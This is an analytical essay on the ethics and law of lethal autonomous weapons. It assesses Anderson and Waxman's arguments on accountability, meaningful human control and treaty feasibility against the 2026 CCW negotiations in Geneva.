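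The ICRC's version partly avoids the boundary problem because it depends on what the weapon targets as well as how autonomous it is. An ICRC official quoted by Al-Monitor (2026) stressed that the organisation does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons. It would prohibit those that target people and those whose effects the operators cannot adequately predict. But a weapon that attacks only objects can still kill people. Tanks have crews, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently targeting propane. A rule against targeting people would have covered the attack near Bakhmut but not the one in Zaporizhzhia.

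Anderson and Waxman give a better reply in their 2017 chapter. They concede that there is "something of genuine moral concern" in leaving the decision to a machine, and that it diminishes the dignity of the life taken. But they argue that dignity has to give way at some point if the machine clearly kills fewer people and does less damage. Anyone who disagrees must accept more deaths for the sake of having a person decide. That position is uncomfortable but coherent, so Anderson and Waxman have not refuted the absolute principle they reject. People who oppose torture even when it might save lives hold a similar position.

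Their concession also implies that if a machine's decision to kill diminishes dignity at all, a machine that performs only as well as a human soldier is morally worse than the soldier, and would have to perform clearly better to compensate. Yet the same chapter ends by recommending rules that are strictly neutral between the two. Without figures on civilian harm, no one has shown that any weapon meets the higher standard.

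### Who is accountable

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, argued in 2007 that a just war requires someone who can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it, and that autonomous weapons leave no such person. Anderson and Waxman explain why responsibility is hard to assign. Soldiers in the field cannot be expected to understand the program, and planners cannot know exactly how the machine will perform in combat. Engineers are subject to product liability law, which was not written for war crimes. In its 2015 report *Mind the Gap*, Human Rights Watch argued that commanders would escape punishment except in the rare cases where they meant to use the weapon for a crime.

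*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) applies the argument to the war in Ukraine. When the enemy jams a drone's radio link, only what people did before launch can count towards their liability, and it may be impossible to find out afterwards what the drone detected. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. In Zaporizhzhia the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", so it is hard to say who intended the three deaths. Schmitt replies that those who deploy a weapon remain responsible for what it does. This reply is strongest when they could foresee the result.

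Anderson and Waxman make two replies. First, some individuals will still be accountable, including anyone who deploys a weapon in a grossly improper way, and programmers' value judgments may face closer scrutiny than a soldier's because the code records them. Second, and more importantly, they think critics put too much faith in criminal trials. The laws of war protect people best when they bind a whole side, through its planning, its rules of engagement, and the sanctions and pressure that other states can apply. They argue that it would be a pity to give up machines that reduce harm just so that there is always a person to blame.

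The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia supports their point about code, because investigators learned from it what the drone was looking for. They could do so because nobody had encrypted the computer, but future drones could easily have encrypted ones. State responsibility also suits these weapons in one respect, because it does not usually require proof of what any individual intended.

State responsibility seldom leads to a judgment, however. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its conduct in a war that had ended almost two decades earlier. That case was unusual, because the court can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Sanctions depend on politics, and states rarely impose them on their allies. Anderson and Waxman explain where responsibility could lie, but they give no example of a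 state that paid compensation for an unlawful strike and do not show that anyone enforces this responsibility.

Prosecutions over air strikes by human crews are also rare, so autonomy would remove less accountability than the objection implies. Castellanos-Jankiewicz ends up closer to Anderson and Waxman than one might expect, calling for enforceable obligations on states that field unpredictable weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz differs mainly in wanting a new treaty to create those obligations and wanting the companies that build the systems to be liable too.

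### Whether safer weapons make war likelier

Leaders may use force more readily if they expect few of their own soldiers to die. In a joint appeal in October 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC warned that a "perception of reduced risk" to soldiers and civilians may lower the threshold for conflict, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

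Anderson and Waxman call the objection "morally and practically misconceived". They argue that withholding protection from soldiers and civilians so that leaders will hesitate to use force amounts to holding those people hostage. The same objection would apply to remotely piloted drones, high-altitude bombing and almost anything else that reduces risk in war. Safer weapons also make it easier to use force when it is necessary to stop aggression or atrocities. They also think the amount of war depends far more on politics, diplomacy and the nature of the threat than on the choice of weapon.

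The hostage argument is strong when the weapons actually protect people. In Ukraine, drone pilots have become prime targets, and drones that need no pilot would save some of their lives. But the joint appeal referred to a perception of reduced risk. If leaders go to war because they wrongly believe that their weapons spare civilians, opposing those weapons does not deprive anyone of protection.

Autonomous weapons could also increase total civilian harm by making attacks more frequent. A weapon that halves the average harm per attack still increases the total if armies attack more than twice as often. Anderson and Waxman want to judge weapons by their effects, so they ought to count any increase in attacks. Nobody knows how large that increase would be for autonomous weapons, and they may be right that it is small. The 2017 chapter takes up three prominent arguments for a ban but leaves this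 one out.

### Meaningful human control

Most advocates of new rules now base their case on meaningful human control. The idea appeals because it meets several objections by having a person who applies the law, makes the moral decision and can be held accountable for it afterwards. Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed a general obligation to keep such control over the use of force, and a prohibition on weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without it. Elsewhere, it also proposed banning systems that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select human targets.

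Anderson and Waxman thought in 2017 that the phrase won support because it was ambiguous. The United States could accept it and declare that its weapons were already under the right amount of control. Campaigners would take the same words to mean that no truly autonomous system could ever comply. Other advanced militaries would urge the standard on their rivals while secretly developing whatever weapons they wanted.

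They were wrong about at least some of the campaigners. Human Rights Watch proposes duties to maintain meaningful human control over the systems its bans do not cover, which makes sense only if a weapon can select its own targets and still be under such control. Stop Killer Robots (2026) also treats rules on human control as separate from the problem of weapons that target people. It thinks the text from the UN talks contains key elements of the rules but does not deal with weapons that target people.

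The suspicion about governments is harder to dispel. But vagueness alone is not enough reason to reject a standard. The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is no more precise, and neither is the rule that civilian harm must not be "excessive". Armies have made the meaning of "excessive" somewhat clearer by applying it to cases, and Anderson and Waxman hope other norms will develop the same way.

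Anderson and Waxman's deeper objection is that the standard judges the means and not the effects. They argue that the four core principles of the laws of war (necessity, distinction, proportionality and humanity) all concern what happens to people. Humanity, in this sense, requires armies to relieve suffering, and has nothing to do with whether a human operates the weapon. A rule that insists on human control could therefore require an army to use the method that kills more civilians, which is why they preferred neutral rules.

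Their list leaves out the duty to take precautions in attack, which the same chapter describes as one of the three fundamental rules of targeting. Compliance with that duty depends on whether a commander took every feasible precaution, regardless of whether civilians were harmed. A requirement that a person understand the weapon and limit where and for how long it operates would fit well with that duty.

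Neutrality between human and machine also requires someone to measure which does less harm in the setting where the army will use the weapon. The state that built the weapon holds the test results and has reasons to keep them secret. Until such measurements are available, human control could serve as an imperfect substitute. An operator with two seconds to veto a strike has only nominal control, and no one can control a drone once its signal is jammed.

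## Whether a treaty could work, and what has happened since 2013

Someone who accepts the moral objections to autonomous weapons might still oppose a treaty banning them if they think it would fail in practice. Anderson and Waxman made this argument from 2012 on, and gave a compact version with Reisner in 2014. It combines four claims that can be true or false independently.

### The practical case against a ban

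Weapons become autonomous in small steps, so it isn't obvious where a treaty should draw the line. The drafters could set a maximum level of autonomy or a minimum level of human control, but Anderson and colleagues argue that both only look precise. For example, if a treaty banned "lethal decision making" by machines, it would be unclear whether a machine could still attack a tank, because the tank is the threat but there are soldiers inside it.

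Compliance would also be hard to check. A weapon that lets a supervisor veto each shot uses basically the same technology as one that does not, and its owner could probably reprogram it to remove the veto. Whether a supervisor has a real chance to intervene depends on staffing, training and the pace of battle, which an inspector could not see by examining the weapon.

Anderson and colleagues also thought a ban would give countries that stayed out, or joined and cheated, a clear advantage over those that complied. They expected the technology to spread whatever armies did, because private companies were already developing the underlying AI and robotics for cars and surgery. Finally, they argued that a ban would mean giving up weapons that might be more accurate and so spare civilians, and perhaps soldiers on both sides.

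The claim about small steps is weaker than it seems, because treaties often draw an arbitrary line across a continuous scale. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, although a missile that flies 499 kilometres is hardly different from one that flies 500. The line worked for years because inspectors could watch the two sides destroy the missiles. With autonomous weapons, checking compliance is harder than drawing the line, and the point about reprogramming is a strong one there. But it also counts against Anderson and Waxman's own scheme, because a state could get a weapon through review with a strict rule against firing near people, then loosen the rule a week later.

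Compliance can sometimes be checked, though. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia, for example, had no antenna, which would have proved a breach if a treaty had required a radio link.

### Blinding lasers, poison gas and landmines

Supporters of a ban often cite blinding lasers, which states prohibited in 1995, before any army had deployed them. The prohibition is in a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. In a footnote, Anderson and colleagues call the protocol the leading example of a ban on an advanced weapon not yet in use, but stress how narrow it is. It covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs.

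The narrowness of the blinding-laser ban also supports the case for a treaty. The drafters banned lasers designed to blind people without banning laser technology, and a treaty could similarly ban weapons designed to hunt people without banning the technology behind them. The comparison is weaker on military value, because armies had many other ways to disable the same soldiers and so lost little by giving up blinding lasers. It would be much harder for them to give up a drone that can finish its attack after the enemy jams its radio link.

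The early history of poison gas is a more discouraging precedent for a preemptive ban. In 1899 a group of European powers renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which arguably did not break the promise as worded, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and did not provide for inspections. Nevertheless, armies in Europe hardly used gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, probably in part because each side feared retaliation.

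Iraq broke the rule in the 1980s. Syria joined the stricter Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. But Syria's violations did not lead other countries to take up gas again, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last stockpile that any member had declared. A treaty can be worth having even if some of the worst governments ignore it. It is uncertain how much of this applies to autonomous weapons, because the convention relies on inspectors finding chemicals and factories, which are harder to hide than code.

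The 1997 landmine treaty shows what a treaty can do without the major powers, although it was not preemptive, since armies had laid mines for decades. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the United States used almost no antipersonnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty also supports Anderson and Waxman's worry about unequal compliance. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never accepted the ban.

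### A moratorium and a two-tier treaty

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, proposed a moratorium, rather than a ban, as an alternative to existing law. His report is dated 9 April 2013, the same date Anderson and colleagues give for the Hoover essay. He asked every state to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots, including their testing, production, transfer and use, until states had agreed on an international framework.

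Anderson and Waxman's reply to Human Rights Watch does not rebut the case for a moratorium, which doesn't depend on predicting that machines will never be able to obey the laws of war. Anderson and colleagues objected to one on the grounds that there was no need to hit "the pause button", because the laws of war already provided a framework. They also linked a moratorium to precautionary thinking that gives up large possible benefits to avoid even small risks. They could have added that a moratorium on testing would prevent anyone from finding out whether the weapons spare civilians. The major military powers did not adopt a moratorium.

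The proposal with the most support today is a two-tier treaty, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In 2017 Anderson and Waxman described regulation under existing law and a complete ban as the two main positions, but noted that "more nuanced positions" were emerging. The two-tier approach is one of these. Exactly where the prohibition ends matters less under this approach, because armies would still have to follow rules on where and how they use weapons that fall just outside it.

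The ICRC (2026) would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others to "military objectives by nature". A tank or a missile launcher qualifies, but a gas station can become a military objective only through how an army uses or intends to use it. The limit would therefore have ruled out the attack in Zaporizhzhia.

The regulatory half of this resembles the international instrument that Anderson, Reisner and Waxman outlined in 2014. The other half conflicts with their view, because they saw no reason to prohibit a class of autonomous weapons that could comply with existing law, whatever its targets.

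### How Anderson and Waxman's view of treaties changed

In 2013 Anderson and Waxman called treaty ambitions "misguided". By 2014 they and Reisner used that word only for an outright prohibition, and wrote that some international instrument was "probably needed eventually". In 2017 Anderson and Waxman went slightly further, accepting that good regulation "might well require an eventual treaty regime", most likely a new protocol to the CCW. They never supported a ban, but they became more open to treaties in general, and most of that change had happened by 2014.

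Anderson and Waxman still wanted states to wait before starting formal negotiations. They thought such negotiations would push governments into fixed positions, whereas informal talks would let them try out legal views and change their minds. They also expected diplomats who wrote rules before the weapons existed to produce sweeping generalities, when engineers and military lawyers needed specific standards. Under their proposal, a group of technologically advanced states, such as the United States and its allies in NATO and Asia, would work out those standards first. They called this approach "unapologetically state-centric".

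Waxman and Kenneth Anderson predicted that a treaty pushed too quickly would very likely fail. But they never said how long to wait or how anyone would know the wait was over, so a government that dislikes a treaty can always say it is too early.

### Whether states can define the weapons

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman were right in 2014 that autonomy would arrive gradually and that "genuine autonomy in weapons will probably remain rare" for some time. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists said in November 2026 that armies had in a few instances used drones that strike targets independently, but no one had deployed them widely.

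Their doubts about drawing a line have held up less well. The parties to the CCW set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, as dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2023 they asked it to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The group met formally for 30 days over three years. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a report by consensus, meaning that no participating country, including the United States and Russia, objected.

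The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that together can find, choose and attack a target, with fatal results, without its human operator intervening. The ICRC had called the wording of an earlier draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it.

How much the definition settles is disputed. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), argues that this older phrase covered only parts that a weapon needs to work. A military weather station, for instance, would not have counted as part of a missile battery, because the battery can fire without its help. Under the new wording, a network of sensors and computers might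 count as part of a weapon because it sometimes supplies the weapon with targets, and the parts that count might change from one attack to the next. States might then have to conduct weapons reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. The group's chair maintained that the new wording meant essentially the same as the old.

The definition also uses the word "capable", which matters for the argument about reprogramming. Read literally, it covers a weapon that can fire without a supervisor, even if the army that owns it always provides a supervisor who can veto an attack. Iron Dome, however, seems to fall outside the definition when it shoots down rockets, because nobody dies. Such a broad definition would be a poor basis for a total ban, but it can work in a two-tier treaty, where it determines only which weapons the rules cover.

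Anderson and Waxman were right that any line states agreed on would be blurred, but if they meant that states could not agree on one at all, they were wrong. No treaty has used the agreed line yet, so it is still unknown whether anyone could check compliance with it.

### The vote for a treaty and the decision in Geneva

On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 156 to 5, with eight abstentions, for a resolution urging the expert group to finish its work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against it. In 2026 the number in favour rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

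These totals overstate support for a treaty, since a government can vote for talks without wanting strict rules. Anderson and Waxman suspected in 2017 that some countries wanted a discussion mainly to slow down the American lead. But support for a treaty extends well beyond countries that could never build the weapons. In October 2026, 50 states, including France and Germany, which both make advanced weapons, called for a firm mandate to negotiate, according to *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by The Guardian. The group, led by Ireland, proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027. Britain did not sign.

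The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. At the Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. They did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) described how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By early Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left the instrument's legal force open. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 a.m. both phrases had been removed. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group whose founder criticised the outcome,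 so the framing is partisan. But the Associated Press also described the agreement as softened and reported that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia.

The United States also opposed a binding mandate, and either country's veto would have been enough to block one. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States joined Russia, Israel and others before the conference in resisting a timetable for a binding instrument, and largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the laws of war.

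Anderson and Waxman predicted that the states most likely to build these weapons would stay out of a ban, and so far they have. In Geneva, neither Russia nor the United States would even agree to negotiate one, and neither seems likely to join one soon. The prediction fits less well on which states would stay out, because Anderson and Waxman worried that countries like Russia would ignore a ban while countries like the United States obeyed it and fell behind.

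Russia also made an argument much like Anderson and Waxman's. At a preparatory meeting in September, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that the laws of war already applied fully to these weapons, that there was no convincing case for new prohibitions, and that the weapons could reduce harm. He called human control important, but wanted each state to choose its own form of it. This shows that a government can adopt Anderson and Waxman's argument without changing what it already does, though not that the argument is wrong. Anderson and Waxman wanted much more, including rigorous reviews and published policies, and Russia offered neither in that speech.

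The history suggests that haste is a poor explanation for the failure to get a binding mandate, so the failure does little to support their warning about haste. States held expert meetings from 2014 and then discussed the subject for another decade without opening formal treaty negotiations, and several governments still arrived with rigid positions. Austria complained at the September meeting that "a few delegations" had forced fundamental changes to the experts' text at the last minute.

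Despite the decision in Geneva, states could still negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with landmines, and Løvold argues that those serious about binding rules now have to. Such a treaty would probably begin without the United States or Russia. Nobody can tell yet whether it could change their behaviour anyway, as the landmine treaty seems to have changed America's for a time.

### The gradual route since 2023

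For a while, the United States did roughly what Anderson and Waxman had recommended. In January 2023 the Pentagon revised its directive but kept its requirements for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and special approval by senior officials. It added a working group to advise those officials and told developers to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. It also published the revised directive, so other countries could copy it.

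A month later the State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it make nonbinding commitments, such as conducting legal reviews, having senior officials oversee the most consequential systems, testing systems thoroughly, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 states, many of them American allies, had endorsed it by the end of 2024. This is close to the coalition that Anderson and Waxman had in mind, and it formed much faster than the UN talks progressed.

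However, the declaration falls short of their programme in two ways. China and Russia, the two countries they had worried about, did not endorse it. Its promises are also general, and don't specify how often a weapon may misidentify a target, or in which settings. The gradual route was meant to produce testable standards of this kind, which they feared an early treaty would leave out.

The stronger evidence for gradualism comes from the UN. Beyond the definition, the experts' September report requires human judgment and control, calls for people to be able to understand a weapon's likely effects, and sets out measures to reduce risk throughout the weapon's life, according to the group's chair. Russia and the United States accepted all of this by consensus. Slow discussion produced common standards on paper, as Anderson and Waxman had hoped, but in the kind of diplomatic forum they trusted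 least. No one has yet shown that any army has changed a weapon because of these standards.

In the second half of the week in Geneva, delegates considered a text under which the instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". That was close to what Anderson, Reisner and Waxman had wanted, but the wording was also dropped.

American leadership, on which the gradual route depends, had weakened by then. The United States had supported General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but opposed the one in 2025. It had also cut the Pentagon office that works to protect civilians. Anderson and Waxman warned in 2017 that common norms would emerge only if leading countries saw a strategic interest in being more open than they might like, since "shared norms require at least some shared information". When a leading country prefers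 to leave controls to each state, other governments have little reason to share information.
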